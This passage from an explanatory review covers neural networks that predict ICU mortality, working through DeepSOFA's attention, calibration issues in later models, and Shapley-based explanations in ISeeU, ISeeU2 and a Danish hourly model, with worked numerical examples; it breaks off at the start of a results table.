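Most of the evidence on neural networks for predicting ICU mortality is retrospective. Researchers take the records of past patients, hide everything after a certain hour, and compare the network's prediction with what happened. Many of these networks use attention, a set of weights that control how much each earlier hour counts in a prediction. Developers often show these weights to clinicians as an explanation. An early example is DeepSOFA (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2019), which combines a recurrent network with a self-attention layer.

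### How a recurrent network processes a stay

A recurrent network processes measurements in time order. After each hour, it updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarizes the stay so far. In the simplest version, the new state is a weighted mix of the latest measurements and the previous state. This version works badly for long stays. Training becomes unstable because it repeats the same multiplications for every hour, and the network makes little use of patterns from many hours earlier.

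The gated recurrent unit (GRU) reduces these problems with two gates, which control how much of the old memory to use and how much to replace. For each hour t, DeepSOFA's GRU makes four calculations:

rₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁)

zₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁)

h′ₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + rₜ ⊙ U₃hₜ₋₁)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h′ₜ

xₜ is the list of measurements for the hour, and hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state. The W's and U's are tables of weights the network learns in training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh converts it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element.

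The reset gate, rₜ, controls how much of the old memory goes into a proposed new memory, h′ₜ. The update gate, zₜ, then mixes the old and proposed memories. For example, if one number in the memory is 0.2, its proposed replacement is 0.8 and the update gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A gate of 0 would keep the old value, and a gate of 1 would replace it completely. The network can therefore keep a finding from the first night for days or discard it within an hour.

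DeepSOFA has 14 inputs and a hidden state of 64 numbers. Its equations imply about 27,000 adjustable weights, including those for attention, so nobody can check a prediction by hand.

### Self-attention over three hours

A plain GRU predicts from its latest hidden state. With self-attention, the network predicts from a weighted average of the hidden states of all the hours so far. At hour t, it gives each hour i a score, converts the scores to weights, and takes the average:

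score(t, i) = (Q hₜ) · (K hᵢ)

weight(t, i) = e^score(t, i) / [e^score(t, 1) + … + e^score(t, t)]

average(t) = weight(t, 1) × V h₁ + … + weight(t, t) × V hₜ

Q, K and V are three more tables of learned weights, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The second line, the softmax function, makes the attention weights positive and sum to 1. A final layer turns the average into a risk of death.

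In an invented example, a patient's blood pressure drops in her second hour. At hour 3, the attention scores for hours 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.8. Their exponentials are 1.22, 4.48 and 2.23, which add up to 7.93. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the weights in the last row of this table. The row for hour 2 is calculated the same way from scores of 0.5 and 1.2.

| Prediction made at | Weight on hour 1 | Weight on hour 2 | Weight on hour 3 |
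|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Hour 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | – |
| Hour 3 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Suppose that the three hours, taken alone, would give log-odds of death of −3, −1 and −2. The weighted average is 0.154 × (−3) + 0.565 × (−1) + 0.281 × (−2) = −1.59, which is a risk of 17%. Equal weights would give −2, or 12%, so the extra weight on the hour of low blood pressure raises the predicted risk.

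The attention weights don't show which measurement mattered or whether an hour raised or lowered the risk. If hour 2 had indicated a low risk, with log-odds of −4, the same weights would have given a risk below 4%. Because the hidden state for hour 2 also contains information from hour 1, a large weight on hour 2 may partly reflect something that happened earlier. Whether attention weights explain a prediction at all has to be tested by experiment.

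Some networks add a second set of weights to supply the missing detail. According to *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention*, the RETAIN model introduced this approach for medical records, using one set of weights for a patient's visits and another for the medical codes within them. In the ICU, Kang and colleagues weighted both hours and variables. Their model was trained on eICU and had an AUROC of 0.855 on 21,139 MIMIC-III patients, according to the review *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*.

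### How Shickel and colleagues tested DeepSOFA

DeepSOFA uses the 13 variables of the original SOFA score plus oxygen saturation:

- blood pressure, and the doses of four drugs that support the circulation;
- arterial oxygen, oxygen saturation, the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and whether the patient is on a ventilator;
- the Glasgow Coma Scale, platelets, bilirubin, creatinine and urine output.

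The model does not use age, diagnosis or medical history. Shickel and colleagues expected more variables to improve its predictions, but left them out so that they could compare it directly with SOFA.

They averaged each measurement by hour and filled gaps with the last known value. If there was no earlier value, they used a normal one. This happened often, since 48% of the Florida stays and 57% of the MIMIC-III stays had no bilirubin measurement. The network made a prediction every hour from the first until the patient left the ICU. They trained it by comparing each hourly prediction with the final outcome and penalizing errors, which encouraged correct predictions as early as possible.

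The data covered 36,216 ICU stays at the University of Florida's hospital and 48,948 in MIMIC-III, all by adults and lasting between 4 hours and 30 days. In-hospital mortality was 10.4% in Florida and 10.8% in MIMIC-III. Shickel and colleagues also counted as deaths patients who went to a hospice and died within a week. They trained one network on each dataset and tested it on the other.

SOFA served as a comparison in two forms, both recalculated every hour from the previous 24 hours of data. "Traditional SOFA" ranks patients by the score itself. "Bedside SOFA" converts the score to a risk of death with a published table, as a doctor might with an online calculator.

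| AUROC for in-hospital mortality | DeepSOFA | Traditional SOFA | Bedside SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, second hour | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Florida, mean over the stay | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Florida, last hour | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| MIMIC-III, second hour | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| MIMIC-III, mean over the stay | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| MIMIC-III, last hour | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

DeepSOFA ranked patients better in every row. Its mean AUROC was 0.91 when Shickel and colleagues trained and tested it within the same dataset, and almost as high when they tested it on data from the other hospital. They also trained a separate network for each organ system. The networks for the brain, lungs and circulation, which staff measure most often, predicted death best.

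### How strong the comparison was

Bedside SOFA is a weak baseline. Its death rates come from *Serial evaluation of the SOFA score to predict outcome* (Ferreira, Bota and colleagues, 2001), which followed 352 patients in one Belgian ICU for four months in 1999. MDCalc, a website of clinical calculators, cites that study for a table that groups scores into only eight bands. Patients with 6 and 7 points on admission both get a risk of 21.5%, for example, so a model that uses the table can't rank one above the other. Such ties are probably why Bedside SOFA did worse than Traditional SOFA, although both start from the same score.

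Traditional SOFA is a better benchmark, and the gain in AUROC over it was 0.05 in Florida and 0.08 in MIMIC-III. The AUROCs for traditional SOFA are in line with other research. *Describing organ dysfunction in the intensive care unit*, which covered 20,007 patients, reported an AUROC of 0.80 for the SOFA score on admission and 0.85 for a patient's highest score.

Part of DeepSOFA's advantage may come from using the whole stay instead of the last 24 hours, and part from the network itself. To separate the two, Shickel and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Both models used 84 summary values, such as the minimum, maximum and mean of every variable. The regression had a mean AUROC of about 0.80 in both hospitals, below Traditional SOFA. But Shickel and colleagues trained it on summaries of complete stays and tested it on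 stays still in progress. A regression trained on partial stays might have performed closer to the network.

The mean AUROC of 0.90 also needs careful interpretation. After a patient died in the ICU or was discharged from it, Shickel and colleagues carried the last prediction forward into the AUROC for every later hour. About three quarters of the MIMIC-III stays had ended by hour 100, so most of the predictions in that hour's AUROC had been carried forward. These predictions were also easier to get right, because around 70% of the deaths happened in the ICU, and for those patients the last prediction came just before death.

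A doctor at hour 100 needs to know which patients still in the unit will die, and the AUROC for that group was probably lower. The two SOFA baselines were evaluated the same way, so the problem affects the AUROC values more than the differences between them.

Shickel and colleagues write that APACHE IV and SAPS 3 are less accurate than deep models, but they did not test either on their patients. They cite an AUROC of 0.88 for APACHE IV with data from the first 24 hours. The column headings in their supplement appear to be out of order, because the first-hour results are under "96h". With the headings corrected, DeepSOFA's AUROC after 24 hours was 0.85 in Florida and 0.86 in MIMIC-III. These figures don't support the claim that APACHE IV is less accurate, though they can't show that it is more accurate either, because they come from different patients.

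### Better ranking, inflated risks

Shickel and colleagues published DeepSOFA's average predicted risk for each outcome, but no calibration plot, intercept or slope. The average was 20–40% for survivors and 60–90% for patients who died, depending on the hour.

These ranges allow a rough check. With the midpoints, 30% and 75%, and Florida's death rate of 10.4%, the average predicted risk is:

0.896 × 30% + 0.104 × 75% = 34.7%

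So DeepSOFA predicted roughly three times as many deaths as occurred. This figure is approximate because it uses the midpoints of ranges that vary by hour, and because the death rate among patients still in the ICU changes over time. But the predictions would still be too high at the bottom of both ranges, where the average would be 24%.

Giving deaths extra weight in training would produce this pattern, but DeepSOFA's published loss function has no such weight, and the cause is unclear. Recalibration could lower the predicted risks.

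Bedside SOFA instead underestimated the risk of death. Its average prediction was less than 5% for survivors and 20–30% for patients who died, or about 8% at most overall. Shickel and colleagues consider DeepSOFA's error smaller and safer, because a doctor who sees too high a risk is less likely to overlook a patient who is getting worse. That is reasonable for an early warning, but much less so for discussions with families about the goals of care, which they also suggest as a use. There were also about nine survivors for every death, so inflating survivors' risks affects many more people than underestimating the risks of patients who died. A low average among patients who died isn't necessarily an error, since some deaths are hard to foresee even with a perfectly calibrated model.

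### The heatmap and one patient's stay

DeepSOFA displays its attention weights as a heatmap, a larger version of the three-hour table above. Each column is an hour at which the network made a prediction, each row is an hour it could draw on, and darker squares mean larger weights. In one survivor's heatmap, the row for hour 5 turned dark at that hour and stayed dark for the remaining seven hours. Shickel and colleagues then found that the patient's creatinine had fallen while urine output and the coma score had risen, and they concluded that these changes had contributed to the prediction of survival. The heatmap identified only the hour, so the link to those three measurements was the researchers' interpretation.

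The main example is a 25-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis who came to the ICU after doctors had blocked the blood supply to an abscess in her lung. On the second day she needed more oxygen and her chest pain worsened, but her vital signs stayed fairly stable. Her estimated risk of death was below 5% with Bedside SOFA, while DeepSOFA's estimate began to rise. DeepSOFA's estimate reached 50–80% as her breathing became more labored and doctors inserted a breathing tube, while Bedside SOFA's was still 5%. She died after a cardiac arrest, 112 hours into her stay. In the last five hours DeepSOFA's estimate was 99.6% and Bedside SOFA's was 51.5%.

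The case shows how an hourly risk estimate could be useful, but it covers only one patient, who died. A doctor would also want to know how often DeepSOFA's estimate rose to 50–80% in patients who recovered, especially since its average for survivors was as high as 40%. Ventilator use is one of the 14 inputs, so some of the rise in this patient's estimate may have come from the decision to ventilate her. If so, the estimate partly reflected what her doctors already thought.

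The strip of attention weights under the patient's chart shows how much weight each hour received when it was the newest. In the three-hour table, these weights are on the diagonal (1.00, 0.67 and 0.28). The first hour always has a weight of 1 because there are no other hours yet, and each later hour shares the total with more of them. Shickel and colleagues describe changes in attention near the beginning and end of the stay and connect them to clinical changes, but at least some of the early changes would probably appear for any patient.

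### Attention models from 2025 and 2026

Later models use more data and more elaborate forms of attention. In *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2025) added attention to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is related to the GRU but has three gates. The network's inputs also include the time since each variable was last measured.

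*DT-ICU* (Guo, 2026) used a transformer, which has no recurrent memory and links data from different hours only through attention. *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, 2026) combined a GRU with attention over hospital visits and diagnoses.

| Study | Data | AUROC for death | Strongest rival on the same data | Calibration | Clinical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shickel and colleagues | 36,216 Florida and 48,948 MIMIC-III stays | 0.90 and 0.90 | Traditional SOFA, 0.85 and 0.82 | Only average risks by outcome | SOFA, on the same patients |
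| Zheng and colleagues | 58,323 MIMIC-IV and 118,021 eICU stays | 0.888 and 0.871 | Plain LSTM, 0.884 and 0.867 | None | APACHE IV and SAPS 3 figures from other papers |
| Guo, earlier researchers' protocol | MIMIC-IV, first 72 hours | 0.89 | Meditron, a language model, 0.89 | None | None |
| Guo, own protocol | 94,458 MIMIC-IV stays, records of varying length | 0.98 | Simple feed-forward network, 0.88 | None | None |
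| Jafari and colleagues | MIMIC-III, diagnosis codes by visit | 0.82 | Med-BERT, a transformer, 0.80 | Claimed but not measured | None |

Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence on what attention adds, because they also tested a plain LSTM on the same data. For in-hospital mortality, predicted 12 hours after admission, their full model scored 0.004 higher than the plain LSTM in each database. For death within the next 24 hours, predicted repeatedly during the stay, the full model scored 0.936 in MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.937 for the plain LSTM, and 0.919 in eICU, compared with 0.915.

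The largest gain was for deaths between 12 and 24 hours after admission in MIMIC-IV, with 0.959 against 0.912. The test set probably contained only about 120 such deaths, and the gain was only 0.005 in eICU. Overall, attention seems to have made little difference to accuracy. The model also transferred less well than DeepSOFA. Its AUROCs were 0.813 and 0.761 when tested on the other database.

Jafari and colleagues found a larger effect. Their model's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.79 without attention over visits, but it varied by about 0.02 between training runs. Their task is also different. The model predicts death at a later visit from the diagnosis codes of earlier ones, so it does not capture how a patient's condition changes from hour to hour.

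The test patients must have been unusual, too. Jafari and colleagues report a score of 0.95 on F2, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall. An F2 score that high requires a precision of at least 79%. If only a tenth of the patients had died, a model with an AUROC of 0.82 could not have come close to that score, unless the researchers averaged it over both outcomes.

### DT-ICU's AUROC of 0.98

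DT-ICU had the same AUROC as Meditron (0.89) and a higher AUPRC (0.54 against 0.46) when Guo followed the data extraction and 72-hour window of earlier studies. In a second test on the same version of MIMIC-IV, with equal numbers of deaths and survivors, DT-ICU's AUROC rose to 0.97, while that of an LSTM used for comparison rose only from 0.86 to 0.88. Changing the death rate alone shouldn't raise the AUROC, and Guo does not explain the difference.

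The figure of 0.98 comes from Guo's main experiments, which used a newer version of the database and records of varying length. DT-ICU had an AUROC of 0.93 after four hours, higher than any competing model had after 72 hours in the matched test. The LSTM that Guo trained for comparison had an AUROC of 0.75, well below what other researchers got from LSTMs on MIMIC-IV, so it may have been a poor version.

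A result so far above the others could be due to label leakage, where the inputs include information that reveals the outcome and would not be available at the time of prediction. DT-ICU's inputs include diagnosis codes for the whole hospital stay, which could describe events after the prediction. But when Guo removed the diagnoses, the AUROC stayed at 0.98, so they are probably not the main reason for the high score.

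Zheng and colleagues' model may also have a leak. They filled many gaps by drawing a straight line between the measurements on either side. If they did this before cutting the record at the prediction hour, some filled values would depend on measurements taken after that hour.

### Missing benchmarks and uncorrected risks

Of these four studies, only the DeepSOFA study compared a network with a clinical score on the same patients. Zheng and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.888 for in-hospital mortality, the outcome that the scores predict. When they write that it is far better than APACHE IV (0.86) and SAPS 3 (0.79), they give its AUROC for in-hospital mortality as 0.959, which is their result for deaths between 12 and 24 hours after admission. The patients also differed, since the SAPS 3 figure is from Falcão and colleagues' study of surgical patients in Brazil, and Zheng and colleagues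 excluded everyone over 80. Their comparison therefore can't show whether the network is better than the scores, or by how much.

None of the three newer studies measured calibration, and all three rebalanced the outcomes in training. Zheng and colleagues trained their model of in-hospital mortality on equal numbers of deaths and survivors. In MIMIC-IV, where 9.6% of their patients died, this balancing would multiply the predicted odds of death by about 9.4, turning a true risk of 10% into a predicted risk of 51%. Jafari and colleagues gave deaths a weight of 0.7 and survivors 0.3, which would turn 10% into 21%. They label risks below 20% "low" and those from 20% to 40% "moderate", so the weighting alone could move a patient up a category. They cite the clear separation of patient groups by predicted risk as evidence of calibration, but it is evidence of discrimination.

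Rebalancing may still help a network learn. Without it, DT-ICU had an AUROC of 0.75 and predicted that every patient would survive. Balancing the outcomes raised the AUROC to 0.98, and balancing the lengths of the records instead raised it to 0.96. None of the three studies describes correcting the predicted risks after rebalancing.

### What the newer models offer as explanations

All three newer models contain attention, but none relies on attention weights alone to explain its predictions. Jafari and colleagues score each disease by multiplying the weight of the visit by the magnitude of the vector that represents the disease. They fixed these vectors before training, using medical texts and a map of how diseases are related, but no data on deaths. Two diseases recorded at the same visit therefore rank in the same order for every patient, regardless of how dangerous each is for that patient.

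Zheng and colleagues use integrated gradients, a form of feature attribution. The method starts from a reference patient whose standardized measurements are all average, changes them step by step to the real patient's, and adds up how much each input moves the prediction at each step. Lactate, urine output and the coma score ranked high. For one patient who died, the use and dose of norepinephrine had high values when the predicted risk was high. Zheng and colleagues warn that this can't guide treatment, because doctors give norepinephrine to patients who are already in danger.

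In *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019) described one of the earliest attention models for the ICU. They trained LSTMs on MIMIC-III to predict sepsis, heart attacks and the use of an antibiotic on the following day. A related problem was that the attention weights tended to fall on variables that were proxies for doctors' decisions.

Guo's experiments with DT-ICU suggest that the same is true of a much newer model. Guo blanked out one type of data at a time and measured how much performance dropped. Removing the bedside measurements, including vital signs, changed almost nothing. Removing procedures, such as ventilation, lowered recall from 0.90 to 0.60. Guo compares this to how clinicians reason, treating interventions as a sign of severity. But a procedure appears in the record only after a doctor has judged that the patient needs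 it. Removing medications as well lowered recall to 0.32, so without the record of treatment the model missed about two thirds of the deaths.

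## Retrospective studies of networks explained by Shapley values

Other researchers leave the network as it is and compute a post hoc explanation, which gives each input a positive or negative number. Unlike attention weights, these numbers show which measurements raised a patient's predicted risk. The most popular way to compute them comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are a patient's measurements, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and that of a reference patient.

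### The Shapley formula with three inputs

Suppose a network with three inputs predicts a 46% risk of death for a woman of 80 with low blood pressure and high lactate, a sign that her tissues are short of oxygen. It predicts 10% for a reference patient. Shapley values divide the difference of 36 percentage points among the three inputs. The first step is to find what the network predicts when some of the values are hers and the rest are the reference patient's.

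| Her own values | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Blood pressure | 16% |
| Lactate | 19% |
| Age | 13% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 37% |
| Blood pressure and age | 22% |
| Lactate and age | 25% |
| All three | 46% |

Low blood pressure adds 6 points if it is considered first, but 18 (37 − 19) if high lactate is already included. No order is more correct than another, so a finding's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

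| Order | Blood pressure | Lactate | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, lactate, age | 6 | 21 | 9 |
| Blood pressure, age, lactate | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Lactate, blood pressure, age | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Lactate, age, blood pressure | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Age, blood pressure, lactate | 9 | 24 | 3 |
| Age, lactate, blood pressure | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| **Average** | **13.5** | **16.5** | **6** |

The three averages add up to 36. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

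φᵢ = sum over all sets S that leave out i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already added, |S| is its size, and f is the prediction when the inputs in S have the patient's values. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For blood pressure, the sum is 1/3 × 6 + 1/6 × 18 + 1/6 × 9 + 1/3 × 21 = 13.5.

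*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the best-known argument for using this average. It shows that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls if the model changes so that the input has at least as large an effect in every combination. Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

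The proof depends on a prior definition of "absent". A network needs a number for every input, so an absent blood pressure has to be replaced with another blood pressure, which the theorem does not specify.

Shapley values are simple to calculate for a severity score. Lundberg and Lee show that in a weighted sum of independent inputs, each input's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the average. A patient with 5 APACHE II points for age, in a unit where the average patient has 3, would have a Shapley value of +2 points for age. The order in which the inputs are added makes no difference because the points do not interact.

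### Why networks need a shortcut

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes eight predictions for three inputs, and each further input doubles the number. With 22 inputs, each patient requires about 4.2 million predictions. ISeeU, one of the networks described below, reads 22 variables in each of 48 hours, which gives 1,056 inputs, and the number of combinations has 318 digits. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows.

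A method that needs less computation replaces one input at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. This fails when two inputs are redundant. If either low blood pressure or high lactate is enough to raise the predicted risk to its maximum, then in a patient with both, replacing one of them changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant. The Shapley value would attribute half of the increase in risk to each.

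Another approach is to sample some of the combinations. Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted regression to the sampled predictions. It works for any model but still has to run the model many times for each patient. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important Features), which needs only one backward pass through the network after the predictions for the patient and the reference.

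### How DeepLIFT passes differences back

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the patient and the reference patient and records the difference at every step. It then works backward, dividing each difference among the inputs that produced it. This small invented network has one hidden unit:

z = b + 2l − 1

h = max(0, z)

Log-odds of death = −2 + 0.5 × h

The input b is how far blood pressure is below normal, and l is how far lactate is above normal, both in arbitrary units. The function max(0, z), which many networks use, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

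| Step | Reference | Patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| l | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| h | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Log-odds | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The predicted risk rises from 12% to 50%, a difference of 2 in log-odds. Going backward, each unit of h is worth 0.5. A difference of 5 in z became a difference of 4 in h, so each unit of z is worth 4/5 of a unit of h. Multiplying along the path gives the contributions:

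Blood pressure: 1 × 1 × 4/5 × 0.5 = 0.4

Lactate: 2 × 2 × 4/5 × 0.5 = 1.6

The contributions add up to 2, as Shrikumar and colleagues require of every explanation, but they differ slightly from the Shapley values. Low blood pressure adds nothing to the log-odds if it comes before lactate, because z only reaches 0, and adds 0.5 if it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25, and lactate's is the remaining 1.75.

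The errors can be larger. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two abnormality scores, so that the risk rises only if both are abnormal. If the scores are 3 and 2 and the reference for each is 0, the Rescale rule described above gives all the credit to the score of 2. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. In this example, it gives each score a credit of 1, which is the Shapley value.

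Lundberg and Lee showed that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if the reference is the average input, the inputs are independent, and the network is linear. None of the networks in this section is linear, and ICU measurements are far from independent. For example, systolic and diastolic pressure fall together, so almost no patient has a systolic pressure of 70 with an average diastolic pressure. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of neurocritical care, used SOFA and several of its components as separate inputs, and warns that their SHAP values are not independent or causal effects.

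### The choice of reference patient

Keeping the same small network and the same patient, the next table changes only the reference. Contributions are in log-odds.

| Reference patient | Reference risk | Blood pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure, normal lactate (b = 0, l = 0) | 12% | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Equally low blood pressure, normal lactate (b = 1, l = 0) | 12% | 0 | +2.0 |
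| Even lower blood pressure, normal lactate (b = 2, l = 0) | 18% | −0.5 | +2.0 |

Her low blood pressure raises the risk, lowers it or has no effect, depending on whom she is compared with. All three results are correct, but a doctor who sees only a blue or red bar can't tell which comparison it is based on. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

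The reference is the only crucial setting in DeepLIFT apart from the choice of rule, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). A later version, Deep SHAP, can average over many reference patients instead of relying on one, but this can hide disagreement between the results. For example, averaging the three rows above gives blood pressure a score of −0.03, which makes it look unimportant.

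### ISeeU: 48 hours of measurements

In *ISeeU*, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2019) applied DeepLIFT to a network trained on MIMIC-III. They knew of no earlier use of Shapley values to explain predictions in intensive care. They studied 22,413 patients over 16, of whom 2,185 (9.7%) died, using only each patient's first ICU stay and excluding stays of 48 hours or less.

The 22 inputs roughly match those of SAPS II. Sixteen change over time, including blood pressure, urine output, laboratory values and the three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale. The other six are age, whether the admission was surgical, whether it was elective, and the presence of AIDS, metastatic cancer or lymphoma. The network needs a value for every input at every hour, so Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez copied these six into each of the 48 hours.

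They filled most gaps in the other variables with the previous value or, if there was none, the next one. Heart rate was missing in 7.5% of hours, but bilirubin in 98.2%. If a doctor first ordered a bilirubin test in hour 30, its result also fills hours 1 to 29. This is not label leakage, because the network makes its prediction only after hour 48. But an hour-by-hour explanation can give weight to a bilirubin value at hour 5 that wasn't measured until hour 30.

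ISeeU is a convolutional network. It slides small pattern detectors along the record, whereas DeepSOFA carries a memory forward. Each detector covers 3, 6 or 12 hours and calculates a weighted sum of the values in its window, using weights learned in training. For example, a detector with weights of 1, 0 and −1 for systolic pressure gives 40 for readings of 120, 100 and 80, but 0 for a steady 80, so it responds to a fall in pressure. The network averages neighboring results, combines them in another layer, and converts the total to a risk of death.

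The AUROC was 0.8735 in five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the patients serves once as the test set. With a cut-off of 0.5, sensitivity was 75.4% and specificity 82.8%. For 1,000 patients with the same death rate, this means:

Deaths flagged: 97.5 × 0.754 = 73.5

Survivors flagged: 902.5 × 0.172 = 155

Share of flagged patients who die: 73.5 / (73.5 + 155) = 32%

So about a third of the flagged patients would die, compared with a tenth of all patients. The flag is useful for deciding whom to review first, but "predicted to die" would be the wrong label, since most of them would survive.

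Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez counted each death ten times in training. By the earlier calculation for weighted losses, a cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, slightly below these patients' average risk. They published no calibration plot or correction.

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez compared ISeeU with other researchers' published results. GRU-D, a recurrent network with 99 inputs, had an AUROC of 0.853 on MIMIC-III, and a hybrid network with 20 inputs had 0.878. A third model had 0.790, but it predicted 60-day mortality in a children's hospital. ISeeU was therefore close to the best of these figures, although the groups of patients differed. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez criticize APACHE and SAPS for performing poorly in new settings, but they did not run a severity score on their own patients, even though they had extracted most of the data needed for SAPS II.

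### What ISeeU's explanations show

The main example is a 20-year-old patient who died, for whom ISeeU predicted a 57.6% risk of death. Dividing the odds by 10 to undo the weighting lowers this to about 12%, only a little above average. The explanation colors inputs red if they point to death and blue if they point to survival. If it divides up the inflated percentage among the inputs, their contributions are inflated too. Contributions measured in log-odds would not be affected, because the weighting shifts the log-odds of the patient and the reference by the same amount.

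All three parts of the coma scale pointed strongly to death (red), and age pointed strongly to survival (blue). Urine output also pointed to survival, while oxygen, sodium and temperature pointed to death to varying degrees. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez find this sensible because the patient was young and had abnormal coma scores.

The researchers used the average of every input as the reference, which partly explains these contributions. The average patient was 64. If the reference had been other 20-year-olds, the 20-year-old patient's age would have contributed nothing. Because 36% of the patients were surgical admissions, the reference patient is also 36% surgical, which no real patient can be. When staff never measured an input, the researchers filled in the average, so its contribution is close to zero even if the decision not to test was informative.

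Surgical admission does not change during the stay, but its 48 hourly copies received different contributions, some positive and some negative. This is possible because the network's later layers can weigh each hour differently. Only the total can be read as the contribution of surgery, and for this patient it pointed to survival. The differing signs do not mean that surgery protected the patient at one hour and endangered them at another.

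Across the whole validation set, surgical admission tended to push the prediction toward death instead. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez suggest that correlations in the data or interactions between inputs may explain this. They also say surgical and elective admission should be read together, because SAPS II treats them as one item. For the 20-year-old, the surgery pushed the prediction toward survival, while the fact that it was not elective pushed it toward death.

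Totals can also hide large effects. If a measurement raises the risk sharply for 24 hours and lowers it equally for the next 24, its total is zero and its bar is gray. Another chart therefore shows positive and negative contributions separately.

Averages over many patients have a similar weakness, because a rare disease can matter a great deal to the few patients who have it and still have a low average. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez see the low weight of AIDS and lymphoma across the dataset as a possible reason to simplify the model. But only 0.5% of the patients had AIDS and 1.4% had lymphoma, whereas the coma scale and age, which had the highest averages, apply to every patient.

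All this evidence concerns plausibility, or whether the colors look reasonable to a reader who knows medicine. Researchers have used experiments to test a separate question, whether an attribution reflects what the network computed.

### ISeeU2: nursing notes against SAPS II

A year later, the same researchers, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020), used text instead of measurements in *ISeeU2*. They trained a convolutional network on the nursing notes of 16,970 MIMIC-III patients who stayed longer than 48 hours, of whom 9.8% died. The network turns each word into a list of 10 numbers and detects patterns in groups of five words. It uses only the last 500 words of each patient's notes. The median patient had 952 words, so the network often missed the beginning.

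With 48 hours of notes, the network's AUROC was 0.863, almost as high as ISeeU's. Unlike the ISeeU study, this one compared the network with a severity score, SAPS II. Because SAPS II uses only the first 24 hours of data, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez retrained their network on notes from that period.

| Model | Data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ISeeU2 | Notes, first 48 hours | 0.863 |
| ISeeU2 | Notes, first 24 hours | 0.816 |
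| LSTM | Notes | 0.784 |
| SAPS II | Measurements, first 24 hours | 0.745 |

The fair gain over SAPS II is 0.07, which is smaller than the headline gain of 0.12 but still substantial. SAPS II may have been at a disadvantage, however, because all the patients had survived and stayed in the unit for two days. This excludes the quickest deaths and recoveries, which are probably the easiest to predict from first-day values.

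Notes also contain the nurse's impression of the patient, which SAPS II can't use. A nurse may write that a patient looks worse or that the family has come to discuss stopping treatment. A network that uses this information is useful for comparing hospitals, but it adds less at the bedside, where the staff already know it.

The explanation is the note itself, with words shaded by how strongly they point to death or survival. A clinician can read the sentence around a shaded word, which is an advantage over a bar labeled "sodium". Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez chose their examples at random rather than picking the most convincing ones. The reference is harder to interpret than in ISeeU because it is the average of the lists of numbers that represent words, and no actual word corresponds to it.

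### Hourly predictions in Danish ICUs

Both versions of ISeeU make one prediction, after a fixed period. The model in *Dynamic and explainable machine learning prediction of mortality in patients* (2020), by Thorsen-Meyer, Nielsen and colleagues, updates its prediction every hour. It is an LSTM trained on the SAPS 3 variables, followed over time, with 44 inputs in all. The data covered 14,190 admissions of 11,492 patients to four ICUs in the Copenhagen region between 2011 and 2016. The researchers kept 20% of the data for testing and used a fifth hospital, with 6,748 admissions, for external validation.

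The outcome was death within 90 days, in or out of hospital, which researchers can track using the Danish civil registration number. A hospital can't lower its 90-day death rate by discharging dying patients. Death within 90 days is also more common than in-hospital death, and it occurred in 33.1% of the patients.

| Time of prediction | AUROC, test set | AUROC, fifth hospital | MCC, test set | MCC, fifth hospital |
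|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
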